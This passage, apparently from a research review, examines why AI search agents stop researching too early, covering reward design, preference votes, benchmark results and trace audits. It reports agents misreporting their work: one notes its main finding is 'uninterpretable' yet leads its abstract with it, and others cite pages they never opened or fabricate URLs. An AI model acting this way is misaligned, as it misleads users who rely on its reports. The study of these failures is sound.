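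*ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a length tax. In its experiments, discounting shortened runs at every level of difficulty, while accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns. In *GEM*, stronger discounting helped a small model learn to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" or "lower". The model took fewer turns and approached the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time. It could only succeed sooner by guessing better, whereas a web research agent can also finish sooner by answering with less evidence.

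Discounting is probably not a major cause of early stopping in current agents. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discount. One exception is *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which discounts rewards turn by turn. A developer who discounts rewards needs a γ of about 0.9995 to keep the distortion below 5 percentage points over a 100-step search, according to the bound in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

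The table applies these rewards to the checking example. The last column gives the stakes at which each resulting number of checks would be right for the user.

| Reward | Maximum number of checks | Stakes at which this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.02, grader catches all errors | 3 | $43 to $106 |
| Charge of 0.02, grader catches half of errors | 2 | $18 to $43 |
| Charge of 0.02, grader catches no errors | 0 | under $8.33 |
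| No charge, limit of ten checks | 10 | about $25,400 to $63,600 |
| No charge, γ = 0.95 | 2 | $18 to $43 |

### Short answers in training, open questions in use

Developers prefer training questions with one short answer because a program can grade them. *SAAS*, for example, scores an answer by how closely its words match a reference. *Deep Research*, a 2025 survey, describes considerable progress in testing whether agents can find information, but says that reliably grading long, open-ended reports remains unsolved.

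In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified the requests people sent to search-enabled models on a public website. Only 19.3% were for a single fact. The rest were for things such as analysis, recommendations or a synthesis of several sources.

The value of another search drops sharply once the agent has found the answer to a short-answer question, but for an open question, each search may add something useful. If a user values ten findings equally and each search supplies one, every search adds a tenth of the total value. At λ = 0.02, the agent should run all ten.

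An agent trained on short answers may learn either of two stopping habits, because both earn nearly the same score in training. One is to stop when another search would add too little, and the other is to stop on finding something that looks like an answer. On a single-fact question, both habits usually end the search at the same point. On an open question, the second ends it after the first plausible finding. The training scores alone can't show which habit the agent has learned.

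### When people's votes supply the reward

Where there is no answer key, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model to predict their choices. That model then scores the agent's practice runs. A search raises the score only if it leads to an answer the model predicts people are more likely to prefer. This reward may not encourage thorough research if people can't tell how thorough it was.

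*Search Arena* provides the largest body of evidence. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, its visitors asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models side by side, and could vote for one. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on 13 models, then estimated how differences between the answers related to the votes. Both the number of citations (coefficient 0.209) and length (0.334) were positively associated with winning.

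Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare claims with their cited pages in about 800 conversations. Voters favored answers with more irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as answers with more supporting citations (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. There are also signs that votes reflect more than appearance. Sonar-pro won 63.9% of its contests when it drew on more search results and 57.6% when it drew on fewer, although GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Reasoning models won more often than others while citing fewer sources. In a sample of 100 votes, experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance.

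Evidence from more specialized judges is mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) found that evaluators consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations, which it describes as a visual bias. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 12,249 comparisons by researchers. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Results from a second set of 169 comparisons went in the same direction. Hou and colleagues accounted for diversity and content separately, which may explain part of the contrast with *Search Arena*. In the larger set, both models worked from the same retrieved documents, so the votes show how researchers judge the use of sources, not whether they can detect a longer search.

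A randomized experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. The chatbot wrote each answer without searching, and the experimenters then added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but random ones raised it less than valid ones, and five raised it no more than one. Participants were therefore somewhat sensitive to citation quality, but they still trusted answers more because of sources the chatbot had not used.

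Few participants looked at the sources. Ding and colleagues recorded them moving the mouse over a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study of 12 students in which the rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% for all nine chatbots, while satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The students were told to judge the answers' accuracy, so they had more reason to look than most users do.

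Giving judges more time and expertise does not fully solve the problem. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts to rank research reports, which took 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three. Two experts agreed in 55% of comparisons, counting it as a disagreement when only one of them called a tie. In two smaller rounds, where the questions matched the experts' own fields, their overall preferences had almost no correlation with an automatic measure of how many necessary points a report covered (rank correlations of 0.00 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the same experts rated coverage directly, the correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.21. The experts could judge coverage to some extent but gave it little weight in their overall preferences.

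Developers often replace human voters with language models, which have similar difficulties. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a judging prompt with an instruction to consider depth, but the model receives only the question and the two answers. Hou and colleagues tested four language-model judges by tampering with the reference lists. Wrong dates or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points.

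None of these studies trained an agent on the votes and measured its searches, so the effect on stopping is an inference. Votes like those in *Search Arena* would reward an agent for finding more sources to cite. They would give it little reason to run a check that leaves the text unchanged, because a confirmed answer looks the same to voters as an unconfirmed one. In the same run, such an agent could keep collecting sources it doesn't need and still stop before it has checked enough for errors.

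### Whether training finds the best policy

The policy described above would earn the highest score, but training may not find it. One obstacle is that an outcome reward scores the whole run and doesn't identify which searches helped. When *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) removed the turn-by-turn rewards from a search system and kept only the final score, performance fell by an average of 3.9 points on simple questions and 15.2 points on questions that require combining several facts.

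The best policy may also be only slightly better than similar ones. At λ = 0.02, the third check in the example adds 0.023 to the probability of being right and incurs a penalty of 0.02, a net gain of 0.003. Because each answer is either right or wrong, distinguishing that gain from chance would take about 22,000 runs with the third check and as many without it. For the first check, about 90 of each would be enough. Training can therefore teach an agent to check its answer much more easily than it can teach exactly how many times to check. Stopping at two checks instead of three would hardly change the training score, but it would raise the $1,000 user's expected cost from about $15.50 to about $34.

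The amount of searching a model needs also changes as it improves. In *SAAS*, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between training steps 100 and 300. A fixed penalty for searches reduced accuracy, and training eventually collapsed. The algebra predicts some loss of accuracy, since searching less can increase the reward even if it causes a few more errors, but it doesn't predict a collapse.

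An agent may stop without weighing the gain from another step against the penalty for taking it. *DRNoise* (2026) models research as a process that can end at any step, without assuming that it ends at the best time. In the simplest version, the agent has a fixed chance of stopping at each step. If that chance is 10% and refuting a false claim takes three steps, the agent will stop too soon 27% of the time. A larger search budget won't help, because the agent stops before reaching the limit.

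In the accompanying experiment, adding one false document that directly answered the question reduced the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Agents that adopted the false answer also tended to search less. This doesn't rule out a threshold, since an agent that trusted the document would expect little gain from checking it. Claude Haiku 4.5's persistence with a broken search tool is harder to explain with a threshold.

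The algebra is still useful for predicting the direction of change, but its predictions of an exact number of checks deserve much less confidence. In *GEM* and *ProCredit*, heavier discounting led to fewer turns, as the algebra predicts.

### Whether an agent can infer the stakes

The other assumption is that the agent can't tell what an answer is worth to the user, but it often has some idea. A question about a drug dose is likely to matter more than one for a pub quiz, and some users say what they plan to do with the answer.

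If every right answer scores 1 and each search subtracts 0.02, an agent that knew each user's stakes exactly would still score highest by making up to three checks for all of them. The reward must vary with the stakes to encourage more care with important questions. A model might carry over some caution from other parts of its training, such as the medical writing it has read, but this reward wouldn't strengthen it.

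Votes could provide that variation, because the voter in *Search Arena* is the person who asked the question. The votes do differ by type of request. The coefficient for length, for instance, was less than half as large for single-fact questions as for all requests. But Miroyan and colleagues did not measure how much the answers mattered to the voters, so it is unclear whether people with more at stake reward more careful research.

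Another solution, used by Feng and colleagues, is to make λ an input to the stopping policy, so that a single trained policy can apply different thresholds. In a live test on retail tasks, the policy gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with comparable success. Someone still has to supply the right λ for each request.

If the users with $5, $50 and $1,000 at stake are equally common, a charge of 0.02 leads to an average expected cost of $7.21. The best single charge is about 0.003, which allows everyone up to five checks and lowers the average to $5.05. It is this low because it depends on the average stakes, and the $1,000 user accounts for most of that average. If the agent were given each user's stakes and a reward that reflected them, the average would fall to $3.43.

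Prompts alone will not produce all of that saving. Single-fact requests in *Search Arena* averaged 17 words, which leaves little room to explain why the answer matters. A pupil and a health official could ask for the measles immunization rate in Mauritius in the same words.

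## What benchmarks and search traces show about early stopping

Researchers have looked for early stopping in two ways. They have asked agents for complete lists and checked how many were complete, since an agent that stops too soon should leave items out. They have also read agents' traces to see what evidence the agents had when they answered. They found a great deal of incomplete work, but it is much less clear how much of it a longer search would have fixed.

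### Scores for complete lists

Gupta and colleagues' benchmark has 900 questions across 17 fields. Some have a single right answer, while others, like the one about the vaccination study, require a set of answers. Each question refers to a fixed date or an unchanging source, so its answer should not change. Three reviewers researched every question without seeing the reference answer, and the team dropped questions that proved ambiguous.

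A list can include too much or too little. Precision is the share of the listed items that belong on the list, and recall is the share of the items that belong that the agent actually listed. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can't show whether an agent tends to stop early, because leaving out a correct answer and including a wrong one can produce almost the same score. Suppose five countries qualify. An agent that lists four of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.89. An agent that lists all five plus one that doesn't qualify has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.91.

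It therefore also helps to look at the types of answer. The table gives the percentage of each type for six of the ten systems in the January 2026 results. Gupta and colleagues report three of the four types, and the percentage of incomplete answers is the remainder.

| System | Exactly right | Complete, with extra items | Incomplete | Entirely wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09 | 10.30 | 13.66 | 9.95 | 81.90 |
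| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18 | 8.12 | 12.57 | 14.13 | 78.98 |
| GPT-5 | 59.41 | 6.56 | 14.12 | 19.91 | 73.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.56 | 9.89 | 20.77 | 12.78 | 76.86 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24 | 11.74 | 23.93 | 20.09 | 66.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.01 | 4.18 | 21.15 | 50.66 | 40.20 |

The top two systems are statistically tied on exactly right answers, since the margin of error is about 3 points. All of these systems now have stronger successors, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

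Both leaders score higher on F1 than on the share of exactly right answers, by 15.8 points for the Gemini agent and 13.8 for GPT-5 Pro. Gupta and colleagues call this gap the "Last Mile Problem" and attribute it to two opposite failures. Sometimes the agent finds most of the items but misses obscure ones, and sometimes it finds them all but adds items that don't belong.

The name "last mile" may understate the problem. The gap comes entirely from partial credit for answers that were neither exactly right nor entirely wrong, which made up 24% of the Gemini agent's answers. For the gap to be 15.8 points, those answers must have had an average F1 of about 0.66. An agent that lists half of the right items and nothing else gets 0.67, so some of these lists must have lacked much more than a last obscure entry.

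Agents also left out correct items more often than they added wrong ones to a complete list. The Gemini agent missed at least one correct item on 23.6% of questions, including those it got entirely wrong, and added extra items to a complete list on 10.3%. For GPT-5 Pro, the figures were 26.7% and 8.1%. This pattern is consistent with agents stopping too early more often than they searched too long, but an agent can also omit an item because it misread a table or wrongly excluded the item.

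Google's Gemini agent had a 9.5-point higher share of exactly right answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the company's general-purpose model. Its share of incomplete answers was 7.1 points lower and its share of entirely wrong answers was 2.8 points lower, while the share with extra items was nearly the same. Gupta and colleagues argue that producing complete lists requires an agent to search and reason repeatedly. The improvement may come from more persistent searching, but better queries or closer reading would also explain it.

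### Extra items and guessing

Extra items in an answer can come from searching too little rather than too long. Gupta and colleagues describe them as a failure of stopping criteria, but their examples don't involve long searches. In one, an agent lists Pluto among the planets, and in another, it says that Vermont borders Maine. An agent could make either mistake without searching at all, and one more search would probably correct it.

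The only real run they label a "stopping criterion failure" is GPT-5 Pro's attempt at the botanist question discussed earlier. It too may have been a reasoning error, because the model had the right names but failed to filter them.

The scoring formula can itself encourage guesses. If an agent lists *s* items, of which *T* are right, and *g* items belong on the list, the F1 formula simplifies to

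F1 = 2*T* / (*s* + *g*)

Adding an item with probability *p* of being right raises the expected F1 whenever *p* is more than half of the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.8 therefore gains by adding any candidate that is more than 40% likely to belong. To maximize its chance of an exactly right list, it should add only candidates that are more than 50% likely. For example, adding a country that is 45% likely to belong raises the expected F1 but makes an exactly right list less likely.

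F1 penalizes unlikely guesses, as Gupta and colleagues intended. But an agent aiming for a high F1 can include a doubtful country instead of running the search that would show whether it belongs. The extra item would then be a sign of too little checking. No one has shown that the tested agents reasoned this way, but they might have, so the column for extra items can't be used to measure over-searching.

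Claude Opus 4.5 added extra items to a complete list on only 4.2% of questions, but it rarely produced a complete list. Among its complete lists, 15% had extra items, compared with 13% for the Gemini agent and 21% for o3 Deep Research. The 4.2% figure therefore doesn't show that weaker models are better at leaving out extra items.

### Eight attempts at the same question

Gupta and colleagues also ran the Gemini agent several times on each question. The share of exactly right answers rose from 67.18% with one attempt to 74.51% with two, 81.72% with four and 85.71% with eight. This large improvement came from starting again rather than from searching for longer.

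A fresh attempt can interpret the question differently, use other queries, open other pages and avoid a filtering mistake, whereas a longer run keeps its history, including any wrong assumption made near the start. GLM 5.1 looked for its state bird in India, but on a fresh attempt it might have looked in the United States.

Assuming a question counts as solved when any attempt gets it right, the attempts were also far from independent. If each attempt had a separate 67.18% chance of success on every question, two attempts would solve 89% of questions. They actually solved 74.51%, so the second attempt solved only about 22% of the questions the first one missed. With eight attempts, that share rose to 56%, leaving 14% of all questions unsolved.

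On that reading, the agent could answer more than half of the questions it first got wrong, so the information needed for those questions was within its reach. This doesn't show that the agent stopped too soon the first time, because any difference between the attempts could explain the change.

A user couldn't count on the full improvement either, because they would have to choose among eight different lists without an answer key. Running the agent eight times also costs about eight times as much.

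### What agents knew when they answered

Researchers can use traces to check more directly whether an agent had good evidence when it answered. Shao and colleagues developed a labelling scheme for this with experts, who annotated 190 traces containing more than 1,800 steps. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then applied the scheme to 28,493 traces. Its agreement with the experts was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 among the experts.

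The scheme gives each trace an evidence state, which can change from turn to turn. The state is 0 when the agent has no useful evidence, 1 when the evidence is partial, and 2 when it is sufficient and clear. The agent counts as overconfident if it answers without ever reaching state 2, and as overcautious if it reaches state 2 but never answers.

Reinforcement learning reduced the overconfident share from 63.1% to 35.3%, but adding worked examples to the base model's prompt reduced it to 51.1% without any training. The trained agents also varied widely around their average.

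| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Base model with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Search-R1 was the least likely to answer on weak evidence and by far the most likely to withhold an answer when it had good evidence. This may reflect a general tendency not to answer rather than especially good judgment of evidence. ASearcher did better on both counts than DeepResearcher or ReSearch, so reinforcement learning doesn't impose a fixed trade-off between the two errors. All of these agents are built on the same small 7-billion-parameter model.

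The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. Some of that difference probably reflects the difficulty of the questions, since easy questions are more likely both to yield clear search results and to be answered correctly.

If the evidence accounted for the whole 23.2-point difference, an agent without supporting evidence should search again whenever its chance of finding good evidence exceeded a low threshold of about 9% (0.02/0.232), because the reward described earlier subtracts 0.02 for each search. If the evidence accounted for only a quarter of the difference, the threshold would rise to 34%, and many of the same stops would look reasonable.

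Shao and colleagues also examined when the agents answered. An agent that waits for evidence should answer sooner in traces where it has found good evidence than in traces where it hasn't, but the timing was very similar in both groups. This is some of the best evidence that these agents' decisions to stop depended only loosely on what they had found.

The same insensitivity can also cause over-searching. One ReSearch agent was asked to name the winner of the first celebrity edition of *Big Brother* on Britain's Channel 5. It retrieved a passage that named Jack Dee as the winner, then wrote that it still needed to find the winner and searched again. It eventually gave the right answer. Scoring only the final answer would count this run as a success despite the wasted searches.

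Agents with poor evidence recovered fastest when they refined their query or asked a follow-up question. Repeating a query barely helped. So when an agent stopped on weak evidence, the benefit of continuing would have depended on whether it would have tried something new.

### What counts as good evidence

A weakness in the labelling scheme makes the 35.3% hard to interpret. To label evidence as sufficient or not, the language model is given a search query and its results. It is told to judge whether the results contain enough to answer that query, not whether the agent can now answer the user's original question.

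The difference matters for questions that require several facts, which make up four of the seven question sets. Suppose a user asks for the mayor of the town where a certain novelist was born. A search for the novelist's birthplace may return a clear answer, which puts the trace in state 2. If the agent then guesses the mayor, the trace doesn't count as overconfident, because the agent had found good evidence at some point. The scheme can therefore miss premature answers to questions of this kind.

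It can also count reasonable answers as premature, because a model's memory of a fact may be reliable enough that an inconclusive search is no reason to doubt it. Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions that the agents could answer correctly without searching, but they couldn't remove every case in which memory supplied part of the answer.

These errors shift the rates in opposite directions, and the figures don't show which error is larger. The comparison between agents is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same scheme applied to all of them.

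### Two figures for the same agents

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of software documentation, cites Shao and colleagues as finding that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of traces. That is more than twice the other figure for these agents, 35.3%.

Both numbers come from the first version of the work by Shao and colleagues. They report the 35.3% in their main results and explicitly define it as counting answers in traces that never reached state 2. The 76.5% comes from a supplementary discussion of answer timing, where they describe it in nearly the same words without defining it separately.

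The two figures can't both be shares of all traces under that definition. A trace ends when the agent answers, so an agent that answers before reaching good evidence never reaches it. The 76.5% may cover only traces that ended with an answer, which would require about 46% of all traces to have ended that way. Shao and colleagues don't say whether this was so.

The study later appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but the abstract of that version gives neither figure, and the conflict remains unresolved. The 35.3% figure is better to cite because its meaning is clear, and the 76.5% figure shouldn't be used as evidence that the problem is worse.

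### Stopping at the first plausible page

Liu and colleagues tested much more recent agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to maintain the user documentation of open-source software. Each agent received a project's files as they stood before a change, and either the code change or a user's report of missing documentation. It then had to edit the documentation or decide that no edit was necessary.

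The agents had no web access because the real documentation edits are public and a connected agent could copy them. In an earlier trial with web access, 26 of 85 runs had retrieved the published solution. The lack of web access makes the study indirect evidence about web research, but the agents still had to find facts scattered across many sources and decide when they had enough. When an agent missed a decisive file, the closed setting often let the auditors establish that the file was there to find.

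Liu and colleagues audited 1,267 edits and the traces behind them, and assigned one or more causes to each serious problem. In 33.1% of these problems, the agent found related material but stopped before it reached the decisive evidence, then filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it found one reasonable page to edit and didn't check whether the change affected other pages. The second pattern is satisficing in Simon's sense, but the agent's standard was too low for the job.

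An edit could have both causes, so the share with at least one of them is between 33% and 63%. The agent also failed in other ways. In 27.5% of cases, it read the relevant evidence but left it out of the final text, and in 26.3% it drew too broad a conclusion from part of the evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overgeneralized in this way in the opening sentence of an edit about Helm, a tool for installing software on computer clusters. It wrote that version 4 uses a new method by default when installing or upgrading software, but the new default applies only to new installations. Existing ones keep the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this correctly later in the same edit, so it had the evidence, and a longer search would not have fixed the opening sentence.

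Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a trace and the cause of the agent's failure. An agent can stop looking for evidence early and then spend a long time drafting and polishing. The total number of steps or tokens is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness in web research. The number of steps before the agent begins to write would be more informative.

Agents also didn't put more effort into harder items. For each agent, Liu and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by how well the other six agents did on it. The rank correlation between difficulty and effort was about 0.03, whether they measured effort in tokens, events or tool calls, and the uncertainty ranges all included zero.

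This may be a stopping rule that ignores the evidence, or the agent may not notice which items are hard. An item can be hard because the right edit depends on a subtle point about what readers need. An agent that misses that point has no reason to think the item is hard, so it would stop at the usual time, believing the work was finished. That would still be a failure of judgment, but in noticing the problem rather than in responding to it.

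Something similar happened when agents decided that no edit was needed. In some of these cases, the agent searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the developers had left it out on purpose, when the agent's task was to add the missing text. A missing immunization rate in the vaccination study is similarly ambiguous.

These results are limited because each agent attempted each item only once, human reviewers validated only part of the evaluation, and two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents. The agents also lacked web access, but this seems to have mattered little. Of the 683 traces from items that every agent failed, only 10 showed an agent trying to get outside evidence that a correct edit required.

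### Finding a flaw and stopping anyway

The failures described so far could all come from an agent believing it has enough evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* documents a different kind of stop. In 82.5% of its 800 traces, the agent diagnosed a critical problem in its work during its final review and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

The tasks come from published scientific papers. Each one gives an agent what was known before a paper and the puzzle the paper addressed. The agent must then form a hypothesis, consult the literature, run an analysis and write a report. The runs averaged 92 steps and covered eight combinations of model and software, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

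In one run, the agent had to find out whether a simple statistical model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had hardly learned anything. Its R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always predicting the average, was 0.076. The agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical.

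In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with a single line of code, but it did neither and opened its report's abstract with the 22.4% figure. This is one of the clearest cases of premature stopping in these studies, because the next step would have taken little effort and could have overturned the main result.

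Better evidence gathering wouldn't prevent this failure, because the agent judged sufficiency correctly but didn't act on its judgment. The study suggests that software could reject a report until the agent has either fixed a flaw it identified or withdrawn the affected claim, but it didn't test this remedy. Such a check couldn't help if the agent never noticed the flaw.

In another run, the agent gave up early on one problem and continued too long on another. It had six related physics problems and was scored on its average across all six. By the fourth attempt, one problem's score was −12.1, which was lowering the average. The agent recognized this, made a single focused attempt to fix it, and decided that the data didn't allow a better result. It then worked on a problem where it had already beaten the best published result, and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79.

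That work improved the average by 0.07. Raising the worst score from −12.1 to about −11.7 would have improved it by the same amount. Two further attempts changed nothing. The agent might have been right that the data limited the score on the worst problem, but one unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence for that. We can't judge from the length of this run whether the agent stopped at the right time, because it did too little work on one part and too much on another.

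Thin searching was also common. The study gave this label to 54.9% of traces. Stopping early while carrying out a plan has a separate label and seems to have been rarer. That label and two related ones, for polishing a minor part of the work and for clinging to a failed approach, together made up only about 3% of the 12,712 labels in the study, compared with about 3.5% for thin searching alone.

These proportions depend on how the study classifies failures. An agent that reads two papers and starts its analysis has stopped searching early, but the study would label its trace as thin searching. Early stopping may therefore look rare or common depending on which labels a reader counts.

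Another language model assigned the labels after reading each run's code, logs and report. Human experts checked 50 traces, and about 85% of the model's labels matched theirs. But the study treats the labels for shallow thinking, which include both thin searching and early stopping, as less reliable than others, and gives no separate agreement figure for them. The 54.9% figure could easily be several points too high or too low.

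The runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, and the study doesn't compare failures with how much of each was left. Some agents may have stopped searching early because they were running out of time or tokens. This explanation is less likely for the energy forecast, since one line of code would have been enough.

### What a trace can prove about a stop

A trace can show which pages an agent opened, what it had found, and whether a limit ended the run. This is often enough to rule out an explanation. If an agent retrieved a page with the right answer and then searched for that answer again, it can't have continued for lack of evidence. If it took a figure from a snippet without opening the page, the trace shows shallow reading.

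*CAVEAT* found that the agent's own statement that it has searched enough is weaker evidence. Someone who already knows whether the answer was right may read the same statement as overconfidence in a failed run and good judgment in a successful one. Auditors could reduce this bias by labelling the stop before they see whether the answer was right.

The bad edits also need to be compared with good ones. If agents stopped at the first plausible page in 30% of bad edits and 30% of good ones, that habit wouldn't explain why some edits were bad. Liu and colleagues had almost no good edits for comparison, because only 1.3% of the audited edits were free of serious defects. Their account of individual failures may still be right, since an agent that never opened a page couldn't have updated it. But the percentages don't measure how much better the edits would be if agents searched longer.

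The main thing missing from a trace is what the next search would have found. When the decisive file was in the project, the auditors could see that further reading might have reached it. But on the web, the decisive page may not exist, or the agent's queries may never lead to it, as often happened in Liu and Zhu's study.

Researchers can test whether an agent stopped too early by returning it to the point where it stopped and making it continue. They would need to count the answers that get worse as well as those that improve. Suppose five more searches, at a dollar each, corrected 8% of answers and made 1% wrong. The extra $5 would be worth spending if a wrong answer would cost the user more than about $71, but the agent would have been right to stop if the user had only $50 at stake.

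## How much of each source agents read

After a search, the agent decides which of the returned pages to open and, after each part it reads, whether to read on. Deciding when to stop reading a source is separate from deciding when to stop searching. Reading on is worthwhile if the rest of the page is likely enough to change the answer to justify the time and context window space it takes. An agent can search persistently but read only a little of each source, as Liu and Zhu's agents did.

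### What the agent sees of a page

Suppose a page about one of the small countries in the vaccination study gives a measles immunization rate of 88% in its first paragraph. A note near the end corrects the figure to 82%, which is below the study's minimum of 85%. The country doesn't belong on the list, but the agent may never receive the note.

At first, the agent gets only a title and a snippet from each source. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its snippets had a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words. A snippet chosen to match a query about immunization rates would probably include the 88% figure but not the correction.

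Some search tools return the beginning of each page instead. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The documents averaged 5,179 words, so the agent saw roughly 7% of an average-length document and would not see a note near the end.

An agent that opens a page doesn't always get all of it. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, a read returns at most 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a median paper. The agent can often ask for more. The prompt in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tells the agent to start with a moderate portion of a document and continue if the text is incomplete and still relevant. But an agent that already has its 88% may see no reason to read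 further.

A tool that searches within a document lets an agent find a passage near the end of a long page without reading everything before it. *OpenResearcher* (2026) gives its agent one tool for searching the collection, another for opening a document and a third for finding a passage inside it. The third tool helps only if the agent searches for the right words. A search for "measles 2023" could miss a correction headed "Revised coverage estimates". An agent that loads the full text will have the correction in its input, but may still overlook it.

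Singha Roy and colleagues give a real example of contrary evidence inside a cited paper. A research agent concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, an established image generator. One of its sources was the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. Emu3 beats SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, in the paper's human evaluation, but one of the paper's tables shows it scoring lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test. An agent that saw only the human evaluation could easily write a conclusion that the paper as a whole doesn't support.

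### How often agents open the pages they cite

Singha Roy and colleagues call this kind of error "smoothing", where a claim has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. To measure it, they extracted the main conclusions from each report, then had one language-model agent search all the cited documents for support and another search them for qualifications and counterevidence. GPT-5 scored each conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

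They also counted how many of the cited links each system had opened. The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions.

| System | Links cited | Share opened | Mean smoothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 496 | 19% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 611 | 28% | 1.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,458 | 2% | 2.52 |
| QUEST | 294 | 74% | 2.50 |

Luna and Sonnet 5 each wrote more than 40 of their 65 reports without opening any of the pages they cited. For Sonnet 5, the count covers only explicit requests for a page, so it would miss any page text that arrived with the search results. Even so, a long list of citations is poor evidence that an agent read its sources, since Sonnet 5 cited about three times as many links as Luna but opened about a third as many.

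The table also gives a reason for caution about telling agents to open more pages, because opening a page is evidently not enough to ensure a faithful summary. QUEST opened 74% of its cited links and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%, yet their smoothing scores were almost the same. The systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reading is useless.

According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, so nobody could have opened those pages. The study suggests allowing agents to cite only pages they have visited. On ResearcherBench, that rule would have removed four out of five of Luna's citations, unless Luna had responded by opening those pages too.

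In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked whether cited pages supported the claims made by six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Fabrications, which nothing the agent retrieved supports, made up 10–15% of claims. Misattributions, which are supported by a retrieved document other than the one cited, made up 7–21%. Together they made up 22–32%, depending on the agent. These rates don't apply to everyday requests, because Zhan and colleagues selected or created the 100 tasks to provoke such errors.

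More reading would prevent only some of these errors. When an agent misattributes a claim, it has the supporting text but cites the wrong page. Zhan and colleagues also scored each agent on how much it passed over highly relevant passages in favor of less relevant ones. Salesforce's agent had the best score on this measure but the highest rate of misattribution.

### What more text changes

With documents cut to their first 512 tokens in *BrowseComp-Plus*, at least one document still contained the answer for 86.5% of the questions. But these questions describe their subject through several clues, with an average of six supporting documents each, so an agent can see the right name and still lack the evidence that identifies it as the answer.

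Chen and colleagues tested the effect of giving two agents a tool for reading whole documents. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, and it read an average of 1.85 documents per question. It also ran about 16% more searches, so reading may not account for the entire gain. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, read a document on at most about one question in four. Its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 11.7%, a difference of 11 questions that could easily be chance.

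Reading was still not the main obstacle for either model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at the start, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of the remaining gap came from documents the agent hadn't found.

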